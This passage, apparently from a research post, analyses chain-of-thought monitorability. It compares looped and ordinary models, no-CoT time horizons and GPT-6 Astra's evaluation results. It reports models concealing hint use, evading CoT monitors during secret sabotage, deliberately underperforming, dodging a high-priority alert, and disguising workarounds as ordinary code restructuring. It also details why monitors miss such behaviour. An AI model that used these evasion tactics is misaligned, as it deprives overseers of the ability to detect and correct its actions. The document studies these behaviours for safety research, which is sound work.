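| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | – | 3B | 44 | 81.35 | 78.75 | 95.24 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Size | 4B | 32 | 70.25 | 76.94 | 90.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Size | 4.5B (effective) | 42 | 72.53 | 66.22 | 80.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Layers | 21B, 3.6B active | 24 | 67.18 | 69.46 | 79.05 |
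| Qwen3.5-2B | Layers | 2B | 24 | 66.08 | 69.36 | 85.94 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effective depth | 35B, 3B active | 40 | 73.40 | 79.25 | 89.03 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Effective depth | 30B, 3B active | 47 | 76.92 | 75.40 | 93.48 |

The looped model had the highest average with the plain hint and under monitor-aware evasion, and the second highest under direct concealment. (The paper's text gives the ordinary models' range with the plain hint as 67.18% to 76.92%, but its table lists Qwen3.5-2B at 66.08%.) Wang and colleagues conclude that a looped architecture does not by itself make a model less monitorable, though they say this can't be read as a strictly causal result because the models also differ in training and capability.

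### How the matching rule changes the result

GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small subnetworks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them, so the number of parameters active for any one token is smaller than the total. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about twelve times as many total parameters as Nanbeige but the same number active per token.

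Which models are closest in size to Nanbeige depends on whether we count total or active parameters. The small Qwen models and Gemma are closest in total parameters. But all three mixture-of-experts models are closer in active parameters than Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma are, the two models that Wang and colleagues chose for their size.

Each matching rule pairs Nanbeige with a different Qwen3.5 model, and the choice affects the result. Under direct concealment, Nanbeige scores 1.8 points higher than the 4B model, which matches it on parameter count, and 9.4 points higher than the 2B model, which matches it on layers. It scores half a point lower than the 35B model, which matches it on effective depth. With the plain hint, Nanbeige leads the 4B, 2B and 35B models by 11.1, 15.3 and 8.0 points, respectively.

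Within this family, the larger models also scored higher with the plain hint and under direct concealment. Matching by number of layers may therefore make the looped model look better, because it is then compared with the smallest Qwen model. The trend doesn't fit the idea that more capable models are harder to monitor, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because there are only three models and the score depends on unaided accuracy.

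A model can also satisfy more than one rule. Gemma has 42 effective layers, closer to Nanbeige's 44 than either model in the effective-depth group. If Gemma replaced Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in that group, Nanbeige's average lead over the group under direct concealment would rise from 1.4 to 7.9 points.

None of the rules matches models on computation per token. Nanbeige uses its layers' weights twice, so it does nearly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters, while the six ordinary models use between 2 and 4.5 billion. Matching on effective depth doesn't solve this, because layers vary in width, and two models with 44 layers can do very different amounts of computation in each layer.

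The comparison also provides little evidence about models much deeper than today's ordinary ones, though it provides more about the reuse of weights. If the number of layers is a rough guide to opaque serial depth, Nanbeige is no deeper than GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 47 layers without looping.

### What size of penalty the scores could hide

If looping greatly reduced monitorability, Nanbeige would probably have scored below most of the ordinary models. It didn't, so the experiment provides no evidence of a penalty. But the other differences between the models could easily hide a smaller penalty.

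Under direct concealment, the ordinary models' averages differ by up to 13 points, from 66.22% to 79.25%, although none of them loops. Gemma and Qwen3.5-4B, the pair matched on size, differ by nearly 11 points. Whatever causes those gaps could also have raised or lowered Nanbeige's score.

The six ordinary models average 72.8% under direct concealment, 6 points below Nanbeige, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If looped models vary as much as ordinary ones do, a rough 95% interval for the difference between a typical looped model and a typical ordinary one runs from about −8 to +20 points under direct concealment, and from about −1 to +22 with the plain hint. These intervals are probably too narrow, since three of the six ordinary models are from the same family. They also treat all the other differences between the models as random. Even so, the interval under concealment includes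 both a penalty of several points and a large benefit.

The eight-task average also understates how much the models differ, because scores on Knowledge, Preference and Law Judgment were mostly near the maximum, as were Health scores under direct concealment. On the other four tasks, the ordinary models' direct-concealment averages ranged from 34% for Gemma to 59% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and Nanbeige's was 58%. Nanbeige's average was that high largely because it scored 84% on Logic, where the ordinary models scored between 35% and 75%.

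The favourable result for looped models depends on the choice of Nanbeige to represent them. The two Ouro models, which are also looped, did less well. At their default depth, they averaged 71% and 72% with the plain hint, which is within the range of the ordinary models. Under direct concealment, they averaged 63% and 64%, below all six ordinary models. Under monitor-aware evasion, both averaged 69%, ten points below the lowest of the six. The Ouro scores come from a narrower set of questions, and Ouro's training also differs from that of the other models, so these scores aren't good evidence of a penalty from looping either.

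### Whether the models answered the same questions

For the Ouro models, Wang and colleagues kept only questions where the hint helped at every loop depth. They don't describe a similar rule for the comparison with ordinary models, and the published scores show that the models were tested on different questions in at least one task.

The evidence comes from how the score is calculated. Each question had four runs in each condition, so its score is a fraction with a denominator of 4 or less, and an average over n questions must be a multiple of 1/(12n). On Logic under direct concealment, Nanbeige scored 84.38% when the monitor read only the CoT and 85.76% when it also read the answer. Since Logic has 50 questions, both figures are possible only if the averages cover 24 or 48 of them. The same calculation gives 33 questions for Qwen3.5-4B and 39 for Gemma.

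Two models that disclose hints equally often on any given question can then have different average disclosure rates, as in the earlier example with easy and hard questions.

Some averages may be based on very few questions. GPT-OSS-20B scored 33.33%, 66.67% and 18.75% on Engineering in the three conditions, and a handful of usable questions would produce such simple fractions. If its direct-concealment score on Engineering had been 18.75% instead of 66.67%, its average over all eight tasks would have been 6 points lower.

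Some of the published scores are also odd. On Health under direct concealment, the monitor scored 84% on Qwen3.5-2B when it read the CoT but only 29% when it read the CoT and the answer. A monitor with more evidence should not do so much worse. When the hint was plain and the monitor read both texts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the same score, 34.91%, on Law Judgment and Science, although the monitor scored 100% on Law Judgment from the CoT alone. The Law Judgment figure looks like a copying error, and it lowers the model's average by about 8 points.

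When the monitor could read both texts, Nanbeige no longer had the highest average in any condition. It came second with the plain hint and under direct concealment, and third under evasion. Its scores were still close to the top, so the general conclusion still holds, but its exact rank means little.

### Unmatched accuracy and training

Wang and colleagues published pass rates and response lengths for the Ouro models but not for these seven. Without the pass rates, we can't tell how much of a model's score comes from its unaided accuracy, which enters the formula through R. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so Nanbeige could have a higher score because it writes more.

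Differences in pretraining could also affect the comparison. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that a base model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, is strongly correlated with what its fine-tuned versions can do without CoT. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without CoT. So even if looping reduces a model's need for CoT, a poorly pretrained looped model could need it as much as a better-pretrained ordinary model.

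Post-training can change monitorability without any change of architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing CoTs that carry information about its own output. The stage uses neither labels nor a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose CoTs had become less monitorable, one through compression of the reasoning, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. In models whose CoTs had not been degraded, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors and probes to predict.

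Weak evidence suggests that Nanbeige's training made it unusually likely to disclose what it relies on. Under monitor-aware evasion, a monitor that read only the final answers to the Preference questions scored 89% on Nanbeige and between 15% and 66% on the ordinary models. Averaged over all eight tasks, this monitor also scored highest on Nanbeige, at 38% compared with at most 31% on the others. If a model's answers explain what influenced them, its CoT may well do the same, and looping would not obviously cause either.

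### When concealment prompts backfire

Monitor-aware evasion raised the average CoT score of all seven models, even though it was supposed to make monitoring harder. Nanbeige's rose by 14 points and Qwen3.5-4B's by 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads models to discuss the attempt at concealment in their CoT, which makes their reliance on the hint easier to spot.

Nanbeige's responses to one Health question show how this can happen. With the plain hint, Nanbeige wrote in its CoT that the user had suggested a diagnosis code and that the suggestion needed checking. The monitor did not count this as reliance. Under direct concealment, Nanbeige wrote in its CoT that the task was to argue for the user's guess without acknowledging it. The monitor flagged that response, although the final answer could still have hidden the influence.

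The scores under concealment therefore partly measure CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its CoT. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that gave models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the CoT. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Larger open-weight models succeeded more often, and success rates fell with longer reasoning and harder tasks.

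The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability is less clear. In the study that The Decoder describes, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, but OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. The seven models differ in their post-training, so some may have scored higher under concealment because they were worse at following the instruction to conceal.

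The two looped families also responded differently to monitor-aware evasion. Nanbeige's average rose by 14 points, while the averages for the two Ouro models at their default depth fell by 2 and 3 points. The prompts and the monitor were the same, so looping alone can't explain the difference.

### A study that found the opposite

Kuhn, evhu and Westover studied looped architectures through post-training. They reported their result in a LessWrong post of 18 September 2026, *Deep recurrent models are less robustly CoT-monitorable than normal CoT models in a setting*.

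The two findings could both be correct. Wang and colleagues tested finished models by changing their prompts, and a model that discloses a hint under those conditions may stop doing so after further training. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies of reinforcement learning disagree similarly. In some, the models learned to obfuscate their reasoning, while in others the CoT remained legible despite training pressure. A looped model might therefore be as monitorable as an ordinary one at release but lose more of its monitorability when training rewards concealment, which a comparison of released models would not detect.

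Nanbeige's good score could also be due to its depth. Nanbeige is no deeper than some ordinary models, so it might not show a penalty that appears only in deep recurrent models. If depth is the explanation, the score is weak evidence that a model that loops many more times would also score well.

Averaging over eight tasks could also hide an effect confined to one of them. If looping lowered the score by 24 points on one task and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by only 3 points, much less than the gaps between the ordinary models.

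Researchers could test the first explanation by giving Nanbeige and Qwen3.5-4B the same further training, with a reward for hiding the influence of hints, and scoring both models on the same questions before and after. Comparing the changes in their scores would remove any constant difference in how readily the two models disclose hints. The models could still respond differently to the new training because of their earlier training, so the test would be more convincing with several models of each kind.

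## Measuring what a model can do without writing its reasoning

A model's accuracy when it can write a CoT does not show whether it needed the CoT. Suppose two models both get 90% of a test right when they can write out their reasoning, but when they have to answer immediately, one gets 85% and the other only 30%. A monitor that reads the CoT will probably see more of the second model's reasoning. The pass rates for the Ouro models have the same limitation, because those models could write a CoT in every run.

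Two other measures do show the difference. The first is how much a model's accuracy rises when it writes its reasoning, which is 5 points for one of these models and 60 for the other. The second is the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time without writing its reasoning.

### The gain from writing

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, call the gain CoT-necessity and calculate it separately for each model and kind of task:

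CoT-necessity = accuracy with CoT − accuracy without CoT

A gain near zero can mean that the model solves the task with or without its CoT, or that it fails either way, so both accuracies are worth reporting alongside the gain. Guessing also limits the gain. On four-option questions, a model that can only guess without its CoT still gets about 25% right, so writing its reasoning can add at most about 75 percentage points.

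Runs without a usable answer also affect the result. Some models don't choose an option when they can't reason first, and some run out of tokens while writing. In an earlier post on the same experiments, Dhoot recalculated the gains with all such runs counted as wrong. OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b then seemed to depend more on their CoT, because they often gave no answer when they had to answer immediately. On one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash's gain turned negative because it often ran out of tokens before finishing its CoT.

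### Whether models reveal the reasoning they need

Much of the interest in this measure comes from *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a July 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues. They distinguished CoT as rationalisation, which is post-hoc reasoning, from CoT as computation, which the model needs to reach its answer and which a monitor therefore has a chance to read. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes a similar view and treats the CoT as a scratchpad for tasks that take memory or planning.

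In one experiment, Gemini models answered difficult science questions with no hint, a simple hint that stated a wrong answer, or a complex hint that required a calculation to reach the wrong answer. The models could not reliably do the calculation without writing it down. Dhoot and colleagues report that the models followed simple hints far more often than expected by chance and frequently didn't mention them. The models followed complex hints only about as often as expected by chance, and when they did follow one, their chain of thought often showed it.

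In another experiment, the models were told to disguise which science they were reasoning about. METR repeated it with two Claude models and GPT-4o, which also couldn't evade the monitors without losing much of their accuracy. Even GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, had an average AUROC of 0.822 as a monitor, and o3 reached 0.943.

Both teams used only questions for which a model seemed to need its CoT. METR started from 546 questions and kept the 152 on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50% better with a CoT, while the original study kept 59 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of this difference comes from the prompts. METR used one prompt to get immediate answers. The original study tried 20 and kept the best result, which raised accuracy without a CoT and so disqualified more questions. A model can therefore seem to need its CoT because nobody found a good way to get answers without it. METR describes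 only the set chosen with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other two models may not have needed a CoT on all of those questions.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the hint experiment with 11 models from six families, including open models with between 32 and 122 billion parameters. They gave each model 60 questions that it could already answer correctly in at least two of four runs, so that it wouldn't follow the hint merely because it couldn't answer the question. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved how often the model followed complex hints. Without such a filter, a weaker model may follow hints more often only because it can answer fewer of the questions.

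The main score is the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus the share on which it gave the same answer with no hint. With simple hints, the score ranged from 3 points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception at 17 points, but it received a different kind of complex hint from the others.

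The replication shows that the 2025 result isn't limited to Gemini, but it doesn't show why models seldom follow complex hints without saying so. A model may be unable to work out the hint, or it may be less likely to act on a hint once it has to reason explicitly. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations. gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron3-120B and OLMo3-32B also showed little or no difference between simple and complex hints.

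They then added four more kinds of complex hint, each at three levels of difficulty, and compared the gain from writing out reasoning with how often models followed a hint without mentioning it. That rate never exceeded 30% for any pair of model and hint type, and it was unrelated to the gain. If models disclosed hints mainly because they needed to write out the reasoning, the rate should have been high where the gain was small. The models usually wrote out calculations that they could have done without writing.

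This is hard to reconcile with the results for simple hints, which require no calculation and which GPT-5.5 often followed without saying so. Perhaps a complex hint looks like a problem to solve, and models have learned to solve problems in writing. If so, switching from a simple to a complex hint changes more than whether the model needs a CoT.

Training can also affect disclosure. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to four versions of OLMo-3 from successive training stages. Concealment was lowest after supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model on example responses. It rose after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between responses. So two models with the same need for a CoT could still differ in how likely they are to write down what a monitor is looking for.

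### No-CoT time horizons

Gains from different tests are hard to compare, because each depends on how difficult the test is. The no-CoT time horizon puts models on a common scale of human working time. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, record whether the model succeeds without a CoT, and fit a curve in which success falls as the tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

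Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the success rate is 50%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied this method to maths problems in December 2025. He estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the horizon had doubled about every nine months. However, a language model estimated the human times, so any systematic error in its estimates would carry over to the horizons.

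*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks. The tasks include maths, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and questions about scheming. Prompts and limits on the output format prevented the models from writing any reasoning before their answers. For some benchmarks, human completion times came from existing data or small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them, with real human times in its prompt as examples.

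They also measured each question's difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens in o3-mini's shortest successful attempt out of eight, all made with a CoT. These are the results on both scales.

| Scale | GPT-5.5's horizon | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | About 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

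The trend in human time changed little when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured times, which makes it less likely that Greenblatt's trend came from using estimated times. Greenblatt's figure of nine months is well within their interval.

Time horizons for software tasks with a CoT doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and most gains since then have come from written reasoning. Two models that are equally accurate with a CoT may therefore have very different abilities without one, particularly if they come from different periods.

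Ward and colleagues regard their horizons as lower bounds on the reasoning a model could keep from a monitor, because models trained to reason may do unusually badly when they must answer immediately, and because a model might learn to encode reasoning in harmless-looking text. They also stress that the horizon measures how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, not how much it actually leaves out.

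The level of the horizon is less certain than the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 study that uses the same benchmarks, reports a 95% interval of about 50 seconds to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon.

### The estimates for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured Astra's horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling a year, an increase of that size would take about three years. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which could have inflated the estimate. AISI had limited time for testing and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

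*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 benchmarks from Ward and colleagues' suite. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to fit a useful curve. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted success rate was 80% for tasks that take people one minute and 50% for tasks that take them two and a half hours. On a curve this flat, a success rate 5 points higher would roughly double the 50% time horizon.

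To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. They put the horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the imaginary tasks. Each estimate is the median from curves fitted to many random resamples of the data, so it can differ from a single fit.

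| Imaginary benchmarks added | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to beyond the range of the suite |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty, from 1 hour upwards | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

In the comments, a reader objected to the imaginary benchmarks. Astra's success does not fall smoothly with task length, and the reader thought it might well solve half of any new tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and if it had one, we could say only that it is probably more than 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail on long versions of them. That is a good reason to expect Astra to score zero on some long benchmarks, but not on all of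 them. I would therefore give little weight to the one-hour upper limit.

Some figures don't depend much on the imaginary tasks. On the suite's competition maths problems alone, Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41). This agrees fairly well with AISI's figure, though contamination could affect both. The length of task that Astra completes 80% of the time is also fairly stable, at 43 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.3 minutes with them.

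Accuracy on individual benchmarks shows why one horizon describes Astra poorly. These are some of the scores without a CoT, in percent.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Sixteen benchmarks still allow a separate estimate of Astra's horizon. The estimates range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an agent's actions, with a median of about 4 minutes. The median excludes the benchmarks on which Astra scores too high to fit a curve.

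Newly written questions reduce the risk of contamination. In one informal test, the model had to combine several facts without reasoning in text. In four of the prompts, the last steps were to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. These prompts differed in how many steps it took to identify the city.

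| How the prompt identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts in the test, and neither model used any reasoning tokens. When some of the facts were obscure, Astra seemed to manage at most four or five steps, and Sol two or three. Astra's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from having seen the test questions before. But the test can't confirm the 30.9-minute figure. A person who knew the facts could probably answer any of these questions in under two minutes, yet Astra often got the hardest one wrong, so a half-hour horizon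 on maths does not mean that Astra can do half an hour of every kind of thinking in its hidden states.

The number of tokens a model processes before answering can also affect its accuracy, even if they contain no reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition maths problem, Astra's accuracy rose by 12 points, from 77%. The gains were much smaller on most other benchmarks, and accuracy fell on one set of questions about scheming. In the 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, strings of dots did not help the model. Because extra tokens give a model more computation, comparisons of no-CoT ability across architectures should use the same number of extra tokens for each model.

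### Sorting tasks by each model's own need

Two models with the same horizon can still need their CoT on different tasks. Researchers can allow for this by running every task several times with a CoT and several times without one, separately for each model. They can then sort the tasks into three groups:

- **Needs writing:** the model usually succeeds with a CoT but does no better than chance without one.
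- **Does not need writing:** the model usually succeeds without a CoT.
- **Cannot do:** the model usually fails either way.

Some tasks will fall between these groups, and it is better to report them separately than to force them into one.

The same task can belong in different groups for different models. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on multi-digit multiplication by at most 12 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5, and most other models needed their CoT for it. Most models could solve short deduction puzzles without writing out their reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b could not. Models also did not always need CoT more on harder tasks. Ranking tasks from easy to hard therefore can't replace measuring each model separately.

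Researchers can then compare catch rates separately for tasks where both models need a CoT, only one does, or neither does. In the invented example in the opening section, the whole gap came from tasks where only the weaker model needed one. If a gap remains on tasks where both models need a CoT, a difference in need is unlikely to be the cause.

Running each task only a few times will put some tasks in the wrong group. A model that can solve a task without a CoT 30% of the time will still fail four times in a row 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and the task will then appear to need a CoT. Bürger and colleagues use a strict standard, counting the CoT as necessary only if the model has less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They read this chance directly from the model's output probabilities. With sampled answers alone, it would take about 300 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence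 that the chance is below 1%. Ordinary four-option tests can't meet this standard because a random guess is right 25% of the time.

These runs should use the same prompt as the monitoring test, because a hint can remove the need for a CoT. A model may need a CoT to solve a difficult science question, but not to copy an answer from the prompt. For the five MonitorBench tasks in which the hint is the correct answer, sorting questions by whether the model can solve them unaided would not show whether it needs a CoT to follow the hint.

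Even this sorting misses cases like the diagnosis example from Bürger and colleagues, where the model needs its CoT for the task but not for the property the monitor is checking. They define four levels to cover such cases. At level 0, the model may not need a CoT. At level 1, it needs one to reach the answer. At level 2, it also needs the CoT to process the monitored property. At level 3, it has to devote a run of consecutive tokens mainly to that property. They found monitoring failures at the three lower levels and expect monitoring to become reliable only at level 3, when the run is long enough. They think the hint experiments of Emmons, Jenner and colleagues very probably reached that level, which would explain why the two studies came to different conclusions.

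When the behaviour is a separate task, researchers can directly measure how much a model needs a CoT for it. In a test for Astra's system card, OpenAI told models to solve a maths problem secretly while they worked on software. It chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 output tokens, because it assumed Astra could not solve them without a CoT. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved the problems without the monitor noticing.

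This is encouraging, but the number of tokens shows how much Astra wrote, which may be more than it needed. A better check would be to confirm that Astra fails the same problems when it has to answer immediately. OpenAI also selected the problems for Astra alone. Sol could usually solve some of them when they were its only task but almost always failed them as secret tasks, so comparing the two models would require sorting the problems separately for Sol.

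## GPT-6 Astra: a jump in capability or a change of architecture

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it warned that the model's CoT was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier that week, The Information had reported that Astra was a looped model, and many outside researchers suspected that looping had contributed to the decline. But Astra was also far more capable than Sol, and OpenAI had changed the pretraining data mix and the grading in reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have made the CoT harder to monitor.

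### What OpenAI has said about the architecture

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to The Information on X that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that CoT monitoring was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture. He did not say whether any layers repeat. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the same week, guesses from the depth limit that Astra has three or four loops, but OpenAI has not given a number.

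The system card's description of Astra's training covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not the number of layers, loops or parameters. The card's monitorability section mentions architectural changes only to rule them out as the cause of one result, discussed below.

Press accounts go further. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If accurate, this would confirm that Astra loops, but it is a journalist's paraphrase. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, that OpenAI might have limited the visibility of Astra's outputs to improve its capabilities. TNW (2026) adds that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Kahn also writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final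 answer, which is wrong, as explained earlier.

In December, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" looped. The factor of two therefore remains the firmest public information about the design, but it is a loose bound. If it also covers Sol, Sol could be half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol. Comparing the two models requires the ratio of their depths, which OpenAI could publish without running any tests. Sheffield and colleagues point out that their measure of opaque depth can be calculated before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings.

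### What the monitor caught in ordinary tests

OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' suite with the g-mean² score and two-stage filter described earlier. The monitor saw the task's inputs and either the CoT, the actions and outputs, or both. In the first set of tests, nothing in the prompt encouraged Astra to evade the monitor.

Given only the CoT, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths. Given only the actions, it scored higher on Astra. Given both, it scored lower on Astra at most output lengths, so the gain from the actions did not make up for the loss from the CoT.

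OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter CoTs that omit or weaken the evidence, with more of them empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed where both models wrote longer CoTs in three tests: the impossible coding tasks, the ShadeArena sabotage tasks and a health test about missing evidence. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in the test that includes a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In the diagnosis test, the patient's guess changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT appeared independent of that guess.

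The patient test also shows why the choice of text the monitor reads matters. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement in faithfulness. Some of the evidence had therefore moved from the CoT to the answer.

Other gains in the action-only scores mean less. In ShadeArena, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the confidential material less well, but OpenAI didn't find that Astra was any less intent on hiding it. OpenAI attributes the difference on two other tests to the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and says that in one of them Sol's long CoTs confused the monitor. That explanation is puzzling, because an action-only monitor doesn't see the CoT.

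GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in these tests, so it may have followed reasoning in its own style more easily than Astra's. AISI found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than Sol and used more phrases with no clear meaning. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI attributes most of the remaining gap at short lengths in that test to where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and suspicious.

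A later result makes the choice of monitor look even more important. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full CoT. AISI warned that models from the same family might share blind spots. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor a reason for the difference, so the result may not be typical. But in OpenAI's September tests, monitors did much better with the CoT than with actions alone.

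### What a comparison at equal length can show

OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted its score against the length of its CoT, so Astra and Sol can be compared where they wrote about the same amount. Astra looks much worse when the two are compared at the same effort setting, because it writes much less than Sol at medium effort. At that setting, it scored lower than Sol in almost every test.

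Comparing Sol and Astra at the same setting can give a different result from comparing them at equal CoT length. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cases with a long CoT and 40% of cases with a short one, whichever model wrote it. If Sol writes a long CoT in 80% of runs and Astra in 40%, the monitor catches 80% of Sol's cases and 60% of Astra's. The models are equally monitorable at equal CoT length, but replacing Sol with Astra at the same setting doubles the share of cases the monitor misses, from 20% to 40%.

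At short lengths, OpenAI also compared only the CoTs that contained some text. This is a reasonable way to judge the quality of the writing, but it leaves out the cases in which Astra wrote nothing, which are the hardest for a CoT monitor.

Comparing CoTs of equal length controls for how much the monitor can read, but not for how much the model has computed. If Astra used twice as much computation per token as Sol, it would use twice as much to write a 1,000-token CoT, and none of the extra computation would appear in the text. To calculate computation from length, outsiders would need to know how many parameters are active for each token and how often the model applies them.

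The narrowing gap at greater lengths is therefore compatible with either explanation. A more capable ordinary model and a looped model could both do more of a task before needing to write anything. Either way, the CoTs would become shorter, and the evidence might return when the model wrote more. The tests where the gap persists are more informative about Astra's tendency to disclose what influenced it, but they don't show why that tendency changed.

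### What the monitor caught when Astra had a reason to evade it

OpenAI also ran tests in which it told Astra about the monitor or instructed it to avoid detection. The table shows the catch rates for three of these tests. A dash means OpenAI did not give a comparable result.

| What the prompt did | CoT only | Actions only | CoT and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for an attack on a decoy system and mentioned a CoT monitor | Well below the 100% found without the mention | – | 100% |
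| Asked for secret sabotage during a coding task | Astra evaded the monitor much more often than Sol | Much better detection than from the CoT | Almost no successful evasion |
| Asked for secret underperformance on hazardous-knowledge questions | Below 11% for Astra and nearly 100% for Sol | – | Close to zero for both models |

In the first test, Astra wrote much less once the prompt mentioned the monitor, and in some successful attacks it wrote no CoT at all. The prompt had not asked it to hide anything. This drop is harder to attribute to a reduced need for written reasoning, because the task was the same whether or not the prompt mentioned the monitor. The mention itself must have changed how much Astra wrote.

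Underperformance was the hardest behaviour to catch. Both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when instructed to do so. Mentioning the monitor did not help Astra conceal this, but explicitly instructing it to evade detection did. The figures in the last row come from different monitors. The CoT-only monitor was designed to detect deliberate underperformance, while the monitor that read everything was the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system. The general monitor failed on both models, so its results can't explain why Astra is harder to catch than Sol, but the specialised monitor's results do show a large difference between them.

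A specialised monitor with full visibility caught almost all successful sabotage, but Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that would have paged OpenAI's security team.

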